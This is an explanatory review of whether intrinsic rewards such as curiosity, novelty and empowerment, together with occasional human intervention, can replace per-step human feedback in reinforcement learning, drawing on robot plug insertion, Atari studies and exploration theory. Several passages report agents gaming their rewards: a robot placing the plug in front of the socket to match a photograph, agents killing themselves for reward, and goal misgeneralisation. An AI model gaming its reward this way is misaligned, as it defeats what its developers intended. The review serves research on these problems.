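# Intrinsic motivation and occasional human intervention as substitutes for per-step human feedback in reinforcement learning

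## What the question asks, and the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the software that controls a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions leading to high reward become more frequent. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most tasks that people want done have no score, and the natural substitute is a person who watches the agent and judges what it does.

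The question is how far intrinsic motivation and occasional human intervention, alone or together, can replace per-step feedback in reinforcement learning. Per-step feedback is a human judgement on each action or on each step of a piece of reasoning. A long training run contains far more actions than people have time to judge, so researchers have tried these two ways of reducing the work. Intrinsic motivation means that the agent computes a reward for itself, for example from how badly it predicted what it has just observed. With occasional intervention, a person stays on hand but steps in only now and then.

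Some leading researchers expect agents to learn mostly from their own experience. Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a small amount of human data may be enough to steer a large amount of such learning. Silver and Sutton have both since founded companies. Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*. Sutton is building an AI that learns in real time, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

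### A robot learning to insert a plug

One small task introduces most of the vocabulary. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, trained a robot arm to push a USB plug into its socket. The task is hard because an error of one millimetre can make the arm fail every time, and the plug sticks when it touches the socket. Robots have improved a good deal since 2019, but the example is still useful because it has few parts.

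The state is the information the agent has about its situation at a given moment, which here is the position of the gripper and the vertical force on it. An action is a small movement of the gripper, and the agent chooses up to ten a second. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its next action based on the current state. The reward is 1 if a circuit detects a live connection and 0 otherwise.

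A reward for completing a task can come from an automatic check, which is a program or classifier that decides without a person whether the task has been done. Unit tests are the same idea applied to software. The reward is still external because it depends on success in the task, whether a person, a program or the environment supplies it.

Reinforcement learning aims at the total reward over an attempt, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the discounted return,

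$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and let the attempt end when the connection goes live. A connection at step 20 then gives a return of about 0.82, and one at step 100 about 0.37. The agent has a reason to be quick even though the reward itself contains nothing about speed.

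A reward that stays at 0 until the last moment gives no hint whether a particular nudge to the left was a good idea. The usual remedy is a value function, also called a critic: the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Schoettler and colleagues used a common version, the Q-value, which estimates the return after taking action $u$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. It obeys the equation

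$$Q(s,u) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(s',u')\right]$$

in which $s'$ is the next state and $u'$ ranges over the actions available there. The movement that completes the connection has a value of 1. A movement that brings the plug to where that final push is possible earns nothing at once, but the equation gives it a value of 0.99, and the movement before it gets 0.98. Over many attempts the estimates spread backwards from the socket to the starting position.

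Barto (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that a rise in the predicted return works as a reward in itself, so the agent can learn during an attempt instead of waiting for the end. This removes some of the need for a person at every step. But the agent cannot start learning these predictions from reward until it has succeeded at least once, and they are only estimates of the reward that somebody chose.

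### Where a person can enter

This case is easy because the circuit detects the connection automatically. Schoettler and colleagues also worked with two other connectors, for which they had no automatic check. Without one, a person has to supply something in its place, and there are several options.

The most laborious form of human feedback is a score for every movement. Surveys such as *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) class this as evaluative feedback, or critique. A robot that makes ten movements a second would need 36,000 scores for an hour of motion. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls feedback on every interaction "usually not practical", since agents of that time could need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game. The scorer must also know which movements help, and so has to solve the credit assignment problem,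 which is working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result.

If the person judges only the outcome, the agent must work out which steps led to it. The person gives one yes or no at the end of each attempt, so if an attempt lasts twenty seconds, the 36,000 judgements fall to 180. Leike and colleagues base their case on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing the right behaviour. They admit that this can fail when the result is a bare yes or no to a hard question, because checking the answer may take as much work as finding it, unless the agent also supplies an explanation.

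A person can also watch two attempts and say which was better. This preference comparison needs no numerical scale, so it suits tasks where quality is easier to recognise than to measure. Developers commonly use these judgements to train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward a person would give. The reward model can then score any number of further attempts without further human input. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what to achieve, which the reward model learns from people, from how to achieve it, which the agent learns by practice.

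Scores, outcomes and comparisons grade the agent's own behaviour, whereas a demonstration supplies the behaviour. Schoettler and colleagues steered the arm with a joystick, recorded the result, and added a term to the training objective that pulled the policy towards the recorded actions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) points out that a demonstration does not respond to any particular attempt by the agent, and that researchers generally assume it to be optimal. That assumption may not hold when a tired operator is inserting a tight-fitting plug.

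Finally, a person can let the agent try and intervene only when it goes wrong. An intervention is a person taking control from the agent, or blocking its action, for part of a training run. For example, if the arm is drifting towards the side of the socket, the operator takes the joystick, lines up the plug and lets go. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes this as an "improvement", together with corrections that a person makes after the attempt is over. The takeover is evidence that the preceding movements were poor, and the operator's movements show something better. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) notes that one can also treat the corrected behaviour as the preferred one of a pair, which provides a preference comparison.

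The usual measure of this labour is the intervention rate, the share of time steps in which a person is in control. If the operator steers for three seconds of a twenty-second attempt, the rate is 15%. The rate leaves out time spent watching, which presumably took up the other seventeen seconds.

### Rewards the agent computes for itself

An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own predictions, experience or confidence, with no outside judgement of success. The plug robot could carry a small network that predicts the next force reading, and its reward could be the size of the prediction error, calculated without checking for a live connection. The first bump against the rim of the socket would then produce a large reward. After a few hundred bumps, the network would predict them accurately and the reward would shrink, so the robot would get more reward by trying something else, which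 might be the opening.

Intrinsic motivation is an idea from psychology, and Barto traces the term to a 1950 study by Harry Harlow in which rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other explicit reward. Such behaviour is hard to explain as a by-product of hunger, thirst and similar needs, which is how many psychologists of the time saw it. Children explore too soon after birth to have learned that exploring leads to food, and the urge to explore does not fade when food stops following. Barto and colleagues brought intrinsic motivation into reinforcement learning under that name in 2004 and 2005, though Barto notes close analogues in earlier programs, including Jürgen Schmidhuber's curious agents and Sutton's "exploration bonus", both from 1991. Intrinsic rewards require no change to the learning algorithm, which treats a reward the same way whatever its source.

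Barto doubts that a clean line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward (the psychologists' word for external). Barto argues that evolution made both eating and playing rewarding because both helped ancestors to reproduce, and that they lie on a continuum of how directly they helped. For engineered agents, a rougher test is enough. A reward is intrinsic if nothing in its calculation depends on an outside judgement of whether the task succeeded. Prediction error passes this test, but a reward model fails it even when it runs for weeks without new human input, because its scores derive from what people told it earlier. Barto's evolutionary point still applies to engineered agents in that somebody had to choose the intrinsic reward, and a developer who picks prediction error is betting that seeking surprises will lead the agent to useful behaviour.

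The word "intrinsic" can also lead readers to confuse the reward with a learned drive, which is what a trained agent tends to pursue and may differ from the reward it was trained on. The reward is a formula that anyone with access to the training program can read, whereas people have to infer the drive from the trained network's behaviour. Suppose the socket sat in the same place in every training attempt. A policy that always moves to that place and presses down would collect the full reward, but if the socket were moved ten centimetres, the arm would press the plug into the bare table. Learning an aim that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations is called goal misgeneralisation. It can happen whether the reward is intrinsic or external, and whether a person or a circuit supplies it.

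### Three jobs that feedback does

"Replacing human feedback" could mean replacing any of three things, and the plug experiments show them coming apart.

One job is to get the agent to explore enough to succeed at all. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017) describes the difficulty in plug insertion. The goal is at the bottom of the socket and can be reached only through the opening, so a robot rewarded for getting closer soon settles against the outside wall and never tries the opening. Schoettler and colleagues ran experiments in which the only reward was for a live connection. Agents that started from nothing succeeded in 16% or 44% of 25 test runs, depending on the algorithm. The figure was 100% with demonstrations, and 88% or 100% when the agent learned corrections to a simple hand-written controller that moved towards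 the socket. (Their discussion of the training curves suggests a smaller gap, describing the unaided agents as about twice as slow.) The automatic check was the same throughout, but the better agents also had human knowledge of where to go.

Another job is to tell the agent often how it is doing. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, trained a network to estimate from camera images how far a task has progressed, as a number $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and added the change in that estimate to the ordinary reward:

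$$r_t^{\text{shaped}} = r_t + \gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$$

If the plug slips and the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the agent immediately loses about 0.2. When these additions are summed over an attempt with the usual discounting, the intermediate terms cancel. Only $-p_0$ remains, because Nie and colleagues set the progress value of a finished attempt to zero. Since $p_0$ is fixed before the robot moves, the frequent signals can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

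They did speed up learning. On three precise insertion tasks, average success after half an hour of training was 60.0%, compared with 23.3% with the completion reward alone. In a separate plug trial, the robot reached ten successes in a row after 15 minutes instead of about 45, though each method was run only once. No person scored any steps while the policy was learning, but a good deal of other human input replaced that feedback. People had spent about a minute per task marking where five flawed attempts stalled or slipped back, and had earlier inspected a collection of some 100,000 robot recordings. The progress network had also trained on roughly 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human videos.

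The remaining job is to specify the goal. Schoettler and colleagues tried using the similarity between the camera image and a photograph of the inserted plug as the reward. Some agents learned to move the plug down in front of the socket or behind it, where the image roughly matched the photograph. Earning high reward through behaviour the developers did not want is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. Better exploration would not have fixed this, and might have led the robot to that behaviour sooner. More frequent signals of the same kind would have rewarded the same mistake more often.

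When the task is inserting a USB plug, a circuit can detect success, so the goal is easy to specify. Leike and colleagues had in mind tasks such as running a business, where the objective depends mainly on the user's intentions and no instrument measures it. Intrinsic rewards seem least promising for such tasks, because prediction error contains no information about what the user wants. A brief human intervention might contain some, because people step in when they see something they do not want. How much an agent can learn from these interventions is an empirical question.

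Evidence about one of these jobs is weak evidence about the others, so each result needs to be judged separately for each job. For example, a curiosity-driven robot that finds the socket unaided can explore without a person, but someone still had to decide that the plug belongs in the socket.

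## Simulated agents trained on intrinsic reward alone

The most direct way to test an intrinsic reward is to train an agent on it alone, which is easy to do in a simulator. Researchers withhold the score from the agent, train it for millions of steps on a reward it computes itself, and use the score only to measure its performance. No person gives feedback during training. Any skill the agent acquires must therefore come from the intrinsic reward, the learning algorithm or the environment, and the environment contributes a lot.

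### The main intrinsic rewards

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) sorts intrinsic rewards into three families. An agent receives curiosity rewards when its predictions are wrong or uncertain, entropy rewards when it reaches rarely visited situations, and competency rewards when it has distinguishable effects on the world. Some methods combine mechanisms from several families.

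The simplest intrinsic reward is a visit-count bonus. If the agent has been in state $s$ on $n(s)$ occasions, it receives

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. This works on a small grid, where the agent can keep a tally for each square. Camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, so almost every count would stay at 1 and the bonus would never fade.

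Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, get a similar effect for images with two neural networks. The first, $f$, has random weights that never change. The second, $\hat f$, trains on the images the agent has seen and learns to reproduce the first network's output. The reward for an image $x$ is the error that remains:

$$r = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

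The random outputs are useful only because the second network reproduces them well for images like those it has trained on and badly for others. Its error therefore measures how unfamiliar an image is.

Prediction error is the reward that researchers most often call curiosity. In the version of Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, the agent carries a forward model, which predicts the next situation from the current one and the chosen action. The reward grows with the model's mistake:

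$$r = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a short list of numbers summarising an image, $\hat\phi$ is the model's prediction of that list, and $\eta$ sets the scale. Suppose $\eta = 1$, the list has only two numbers, and a robot opens a door for the first time. The model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the camera image gives (0.8, 0.1). The differences are 0.6 and 0.8, their squares add up to 1, and the reward is half of that, 0.5. After some practice with doors, the model predicts (0.74, 0.18), the differences shrink to 0.06 and 0.08, and the reward falls to 0.005. Opening the door now gives a hundredth of the original reward, which is less than the robot would get for exploring an untried corridor.

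The summary matters because raw pixels contain a lot that nobody can predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could earn reward from the leaves indefinitely. They therefore trained the summary by having the network work out from two successive images what action the agent took in between. The leaves don't help with that task, so training doesn't push the network to represent them.

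Learning progress is a reward for improvement in prediction. Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed it for robots that learn as children do. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use the form

$$r = \varepsilon_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon_{\text{new}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the mean squared prediction error before and after the latest round of training. If a single round had taken the door model from its first prediction to its second, the mean squared error would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.005, for a reward of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. When the error stops falling the reward is zero, however large the error still is. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure this. Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate how large the earlier model's error would have been.

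Empowerment belongs to the competency family. It measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next:

$$E = H(a \mid s) - H(a \mid s, s')$$

The first term is the uncertainty about which action $a$ the agent will take in state $s$. The second is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who has also seen the next state $s'$. For example, a robot might pick one of four directions at random. In an open room, each direction leads somewhere different, so the outcome reveals the choice and empowerment is 2 bits. In a dead end, three of the four moves hit a wall and leave the robot in place, so empowerment drops to about 0.81 bits. The reward therefore favours places with many options. The full definition uses the action probabilities that maximise empowerment (giving 1 bit in the dead end) and covers more than one step. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed,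 Ji and colleagues, 2026) calls that full problem intractable, so practical methods approximate it.

Skill diversity applies the same idea to whole stretches of behaviour. In the best-known version, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2018, the agent receives a random label $z$ at the start of each attempt and acts on it throughout. A classifier $q$ then tries to tell from the states visited which label it was, and the reward is

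$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the chance of drawing that label. With ten labels, a classifier that is 90% sure of the right one yields $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and one that can only guess yields nothing. The agent does well if label 3 always means, say, rolling forwards and label 7 always means spinning. Nothing in the formula makes any of these behaviours useful.

### Games without a score

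The largest test of this kind, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robots and two mazes. Apart from some side experiments, the agents learned from prediction error alone.

Besides the score, they also removed the signal that a game has ended, which can indirectly reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, longer games usually have higher scores, so an agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive will score highly. Without the signal, losing the last life only returns the agent to the opening screen.

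The agents still learned to play many of the games. With the action-based summaries of Pathak and colleagues, they outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. They did so in 70% of the games with summaries from a random network, and they did badly everywhere with raw pixels. In some games they scored about as well as agents trained on the score. In Super Mario Bros., an agent training on 2,048 copies of the game in parallel reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

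Breakout shows why this happens. Each brick the ball removes earns points and leaves a more irregular wall, which makes the next few moments harder to predict. Prediction error therefore rises as the agent scores. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen thousands of times and predicts almost perfectly, so dying reduces its curiosity reward. Pathak and colleagues had seen the same thing in Mario a year earlier. Their agent learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward for doing so, because being killed confined it to a stretch of the game it already knew.

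Survival is thus a by-product of how games restart. If death dropped the player into a level it had never seen, the same reward would favour dying. Even in ordinary games, agents do not reliably avoid danger. Burda and colleagues trained agents on both the score and random network distillation in the treasure-hunting game Montezuma's Revenge. Once the agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull and slipped in and out between laser gates. The suggested reason is that such moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. A robot with this tendency would need supervision.

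In a quarter of the Atari games, the better version failed to beat even a random agent. Atlantis and Ice Hockey were among the poor results, and in some games the score fell during training. Burda and colleagues attribute these failures either to scores that have little to do with novelty or to poor exploration by the agent. Pong looks like a case of the first, because winning a point ends the rally and brings back the serve, presumably the most familiar sight in the game. Its agents kept the ball in play for longer and longer while their scores levelled off. In the two-player version, where curiosity drove both players, the rallies grew so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned.

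Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty often rises with the score because game designers follow each success with new scenery and new enemies to keep people playing. In Mario, for example, players reach the next level by finishing the current one.

On this account, people did specify a goal for these agents when they designed the games, years before anyone trained an agent on them.

Montezuma's Revenge tests exploration harder, because its rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. Agents trained only on random network distillation consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on its first level, and one run found 21. In four of five runs with the best setting, the highest score in a single game was 6,700, above the human average of 4,753. The agents did not keep scoring that high, because once picking up a key was no longer novel, they had no reason to repeat it. This is a limitation for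 most useful work, which requires repeating familiar actions.

A related problem is that the reward can run out. The Mario agent of Pathak and colleagues covered a little over 30% of the first level before it met a pit, which it could cross only with a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. It never saw the far side, so it had no signal that there was more to explore. On the third level, the policy learned on the first level covered an average distance of 319 without any adjustment, but only 98 after further training on curiosity. The agent had reached a point it could not pass and could predict almost everything before it, so it received hardly any reward and its policy slowly degraded.

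### The noisy TV

Prediction error has a better-known weakness, the noisy-TV problem. In a typical example, an agent explores a maze that has a television in one room and a remote control that switches to a random channel. When the agent presses the button, the forward model predicts the wrong picture, so the error and the reward are both large. Training on the result does not help the model predict the next channel, which is also random. Meanwhile, the corridors become predictable and stop producing reward, so pressing the button soon yields more reward than any other action in the maze.

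Suppose the summary represents the television as a single number that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so every press gives a reward of 0.125, no matter how many times the agent has pressed before. The familiar door in the earlier example gives a reward of only 0.005.

Burda and colleagues built such a maze with nine rooms. Unlike their reward-free games, it gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on the goal reward alone never found it. Agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and a button to change the channel slowed this learning drastically, though some agents reached the goal consistently after a long enough run. The experiment therefore measures how much the noise disrupts a search for a given goal.

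It also exposes a limit of the action-based summaries. Pathak and colleagues' agent still achieved a perfect score with white noise covering 40% of its view, but its actions did not affect that noise. When the agent itself changes the channel, the change in the picture is evidence of which button it pressed, so it is useful information to include in the summary.

Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in ordinary games, but it arose naturally two months later in the work on random network distillation. The researchers had set the Atari simulator to occasionally repeat the agent's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a prediction-error bonus went back and forth between two rooms. Near the doorway it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so the prediction error there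 never went away. That agent averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for one with random network distillation. Both agents also received the game score as a reward.

Learning progress avoids the trap in principle because it rewards a decrease in prediction error. The squared error on the television is 0.25 both before and after training, so the reward is zero. In ensemble disagreement, the agent trains several forward models and uses the variance of their predictions as its reward. The predictions differ in unfamiliar places, but in front of the television all the models learn to predict 0.5, so the reward disappears even though the predictions are still wrong.

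Hou and colleagues compared these methods in a simulation of a car in a valley and divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. In the noisy version, one extra control froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of bins each method visited, averaged over five runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
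| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Prediction error with action-based summaries | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least, but without noise it explored less than two of the others. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the spread between runs. The drop for prediction error is much too large to be chance.

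Random network distillation protects against distraction by noise less completely than its design suggests. The output it predicts is a fixed function of the image, so the prediction target adds no randomness. But a screen of static shows a new image every time, and the method rewards new images. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a test in which an agent using the method spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent trained to reach a specified goal. The television reduced success only modestly, by about 11% for the first agent and 8% for the second. Mohamed and colleagues report that noise made no difference to their own method, which rewards the agent for situations whose futures are hard to tell apart from other futures it has experienced. The statistics of static don't change over time, so static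 carries no information about which future follows, and the learned representation can ignore it.

### Intrinsic objectives compared with scores and with people

Training a new agent for every formula is slow, so *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) recorded existing agents and calculated afterwards how well each had done by several measures. The data covered 2.1 billion steps in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge, the submarine game Seaquest and a wood-chopping task in Minecraft. The agents included some trained on the score, some on an intrinsic reward (curiosity or random network distillation), some on both, one that acted at random and one that did nothing.

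They calculated input entropy, information gain and one-step empowerment as intrinsic objectives. Input entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ with $p_i$ the share of time spent on image $i$, is high when an agent sees many different images about equally often. Information gain measures how much the recorded experience reveals about the rules of the environment. They compared these objectives with the game score and with similarity to human players, measured as the number of distinct images that both the agent and the people saw, divided by the number that either saw. To make images countable, they shrank each one to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness.

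| Objective | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The score correlated with human similarity at 0.67, less strongly than two of the three intrinsic objectives did. Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic objectives to anyone who wants agents that behave like human players.

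That recommendation relies heavily on the similarity measure, which compares what appeared on the screen and ignores skill and purpose. An agent that wanders widely will see many of the images that people saw. The overlaps were tiny, at most 3.5% in Breakout and under 0.4% in Seaquest, partly because the human recordings were much shorter than the agents'. Matusch and colleagues also did not know what instructions the human players had received. People told to look around would resemble exploring agents more than people told to win would.

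The correlations with the score varied widely between games. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 in Breakout and from 0.00 to 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge, though with seven agents per game these figures are only suggestive. In Breakout, both agents trained without the score earned more points per step than a standard agent trained on it. In Seaquest, the better of the two earned 0.18 points per step, barely more than the random agent's 0.15, while the standard agent earned 0.76.

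### A claim of human-level play

The strongest claim for play without a score came from Song, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Mega-Reward*, who reported the first intrinsic reward to reach human-level performance. It pays the agent for bringing more of the screen under its control. The method divides the screen into a grid of 16 cells and keeps a running estimate $g^k$ of how far the agent controls each cell $k$:

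$$g_t^k = \rho \sum_j \alpha_{kj}\, g_{t-1}^j + \alpha_k, \qquad r_t = \sum_k \left(g_t^k - g_{t-1}^k\right)$$

The term $\alpha_k$ estimates how much the last action directly affected cell $k$, and $\alpha_{kj}$ estimates how much the contents of cell $j$ a moment ago determined those of cell $k$ now. The factor $\rho$, set at 0.99, discounts older influence. In Pong, the agent at first controls only its bat. When the bat hits the ball, the agent gains control of the ball as well, and the reward jumps.

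Song and colleagues tested the reward on 18 Atari games. In 13 of them, agents trained on it scored higher than agents trained on any of the six other intrinsic rewards, sometimes by a wide margin. In the driving game Up'n Down, they scored 124,423, against 8,002 for agents trained on prediction error. Compared with professional human players, they were far ahead in seven games, close in two and clearly behind in the other nine. In Pong, they lost more points than they won. "Human-level" therefore describes a mixture of very good and poor results.

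The formula doesn't include the score, and Song and colleagues masked the score display during these tests. But it is based on the assumption that what matters in a game is affecting objects on the screen, if necessary through other objects. Their example is Demon Attack, in which the player controls a gun, the gun controls bullets and the bullets control enemies. Players score points in shooting games largely by hitting enemies in this way. A designer who knew only that the task was an Atari game could guess that such a reward would do well.

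The method fails in games that don't fit its theory. Some games flash the whole screen when the player dies, which the method counts as control over every cell at once, so the agent learns to kill itself. The method also fails when objects are much larger or smaller than a cell, and when the agent can move the camera, because every cell then changes with every action. The reward still counts as intrinsic, but it shows how much knowledge of a type of task a designer can build into such a reward without using the score.

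### Reward-free training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work usually aims to have an agent explore without a task and then learn one quickly, rather than to test whether the agent happens to play well. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) helped prepare for this by introducing Crafter, a survival game with a separate category for agents trained on intrinsic objectives alone. Mohamed and colleagues use a faster version, Craftax, alongside simulated mazes and robot arms, and report that their agents reach more of these environments than earlier methods did.

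Keller and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 24 intrinsic rewards in the same agent. The agent learns a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will respond to actions, and can practise in situations the model predicts. One policy explores to earn the intrinsic reward and collects the experience used to train the model. A separate policy learns the task inside the model and collects no experience itself.

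On 25 tasks in which simulated bodies balance, walk or reach, many of the 24 rewards led to about the same performance as training on the task from the start. The agents had readings of their own joints and a million steps of exploration. In Craftax, with images and five million steps, the best reached 51%. Craftax seems to be hard because of the game's structure rather than the images, since agents exploring from images did well in a walking task. Making a stone pickaxe, for example, requires several earlier achievements in the right order. Plain prediction error did well in this test, while many of the entropy and competency rewards were no better than random exploration.

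Exploration helped more when the agent could then practise the task. In Craftax, one agent first explored for five million steps with a reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current attempt by novelty over the agent's lifetime and measures the latter with random network distillation. After 500,000 steps of task practice, this agent scored 15.8, against 5.9 for an agent starting from scratch. The agent starting from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up, so exploring first cut task practice about sixfold, not counting the exploration steps.

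An agent can also explore widely without exploring usefully. Keller and colleagues tested 24 methods across nine settings and found an average gain of 0.8% for the method of Mohamed and colleagues, compared with 17.7% for plain prediction error. They had to adapt Mohamed and colleagues' method to their own agent, which may have put it at a disadvantage. No single reward was best in every setting. Belikov (2026) argues in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that more capable systems may need several complementary objectives, along with memory and learning at several timescales.

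In all of Keller and colleagues' tests, the policy that performs the task still learns from the task reward. The intrinsic reward determines where the agent goes, and the environment's program then calculates the task reward for each place. Without such a program, a person would have to supply that information, for example by comparing pieces of behaviour.

### Reversing the score

Song and colleagues mention a thought experiment that clarifies what all these results can support. If only the score of a game were reversed, so that every point gained became a point lost, an agent trained on intrinsic reward alone would learn the same behaviour, because it never sees the score. An agent that used to beat a random agent by 500 points would now lose to it by 500. Every game in which curiosity does well therefore has a reversed version in which it does equally badly. Song and colleagues concede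 that playing for intrinsic reward and being graded on the score "may be an ill-defined problem".

The 75% success rate on Atari therefore depends on the design of the games as much as on curiosity. It would carry over to other environments designed so that an agent must achieve the desired goals to reach new experiences, but nobody designed the plug robot's table to make a live connection the most surprising outcome.

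The evidence on exploration would hold even if the score were reversed. An agent that found 21 rooms would still have found them, and a world model built from that experience could be as useful for the reversed goal as for the original. These experiments are good evidence that an agent can explore usefully with no person involved, but they give no reason to expect it to pursue a particular goal unless the behavior that leads to novelty in its environment also happens to serve that goal.

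The obvious remedy is to add an external reward for the goal, usually by summing the two rewards with a fixed weight that researchers tune by hand. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a badly chosen weight can distract the agent and make it perform worse than it would with the external reward alone. Burda and colleagues gave curiosity an untuned weight of 0.01 in five Atari games with rare rewards. Scores rose in four games, but in the fifth, Private Eye, the average over three runs fell from about 5,020 to 3,040.

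## What has been proved about learning with little human feedback

The reversed score leads to a short algebraic proof. Suppose a robot earns 1 for leaving a drawer open and −1 for leaving it shut. The opposite task swaps these rewards. The robot's curiosity reward is the same in both tasks, so it learns the same behaviour. If that behaviour earns $J$ on average in the original task, it earns $-J$ in the opposite one.

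Write $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ for the most and the least that any policy could earn in the original task. The best possible result in the opposite task is then $-J_{\min}$, and the agent's shortfalls in the two tasks add up to

$$(J_{\max} - J) + (-J_{\min} + J) = J_{\max} - J_{\min}$$

The total loss does not depend on $J$. In the drawer example it is 2. A robot that always leaves the drawer open loses nothing in one task and 2 in the other, while a robot that leaves it open half the time loses 1 in each. As long as the intrinsic reward does not depend on the goal, improving it can only shift loss from one task to the other.

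The amount of missing information may be very small. One word from a person, "open" or "shut", is enough in this example, and ten yes-or-no answers can pick one goal from a list of a thousand. The agent may also have some of the information before training starts. Language models have already learned from a lot of human text, and the sharpening theorem, which concerns models trained on their own confidence, assumes knowledge of that kind.

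Barto points out that the mathematics of reinforcement learning takes the reward signal as given, whatever its source. Most of the theorems below therefore assume that a person chooses the goal, and concern how much of the remaining work an agent can do alone.

### Exploring before anyone states the goal

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts without any reward and records what followed each action. In the planning phase, it is given a reward function and has to work out a good policy from its records, without acting again.

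Suppose the environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions, every episode lasts $H$ steps, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues proved that about

$$K \approx \frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes of exploration are enough, leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that matters less when $\epsilon$ is small. With high probability, the agent can then find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. This holds for any number of reward functions, even if the designer chooses each one after seeing the results of the last.

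For every state and time step, the method sets a made-up reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses an existing algorithm to learn to get there. The agent then repeatedly picks one of the resulting policies at random, follows it for an episode and records what happens. The method can safely neglect states that are nearly impossible to reach, because they add little to any policy's total reward. From the records, the agent estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state, and it can then plan much as it would if it knew the true probabilities.

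These made-up rewards count as intrinsic because they involve no judgement of success. Jin and colleagues also found some theoretical support for the entropy rewards used in simulated games. A policy that spread its visits as evenly as possible would cover the environment about as well as theirs, but the algorithm then available for finding such a policy would need a number of episodes that grows with $S^5$.

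When the reward is unknown during exploration, the number of episodes needed grows with $S^2$ instead of $S$, where $S$ is the number of states, and Jin and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the extra factor. In an environment with 100 states, preparing for every goal therefore takes roughly 100 times as much exploration as preparing for one. The extra exploration isn't worthwhile for a single fixed task. It makes more sense for a designer who expects to revise the reward many times, which Jin and colleagues say is common, because each revision needs only new planning.

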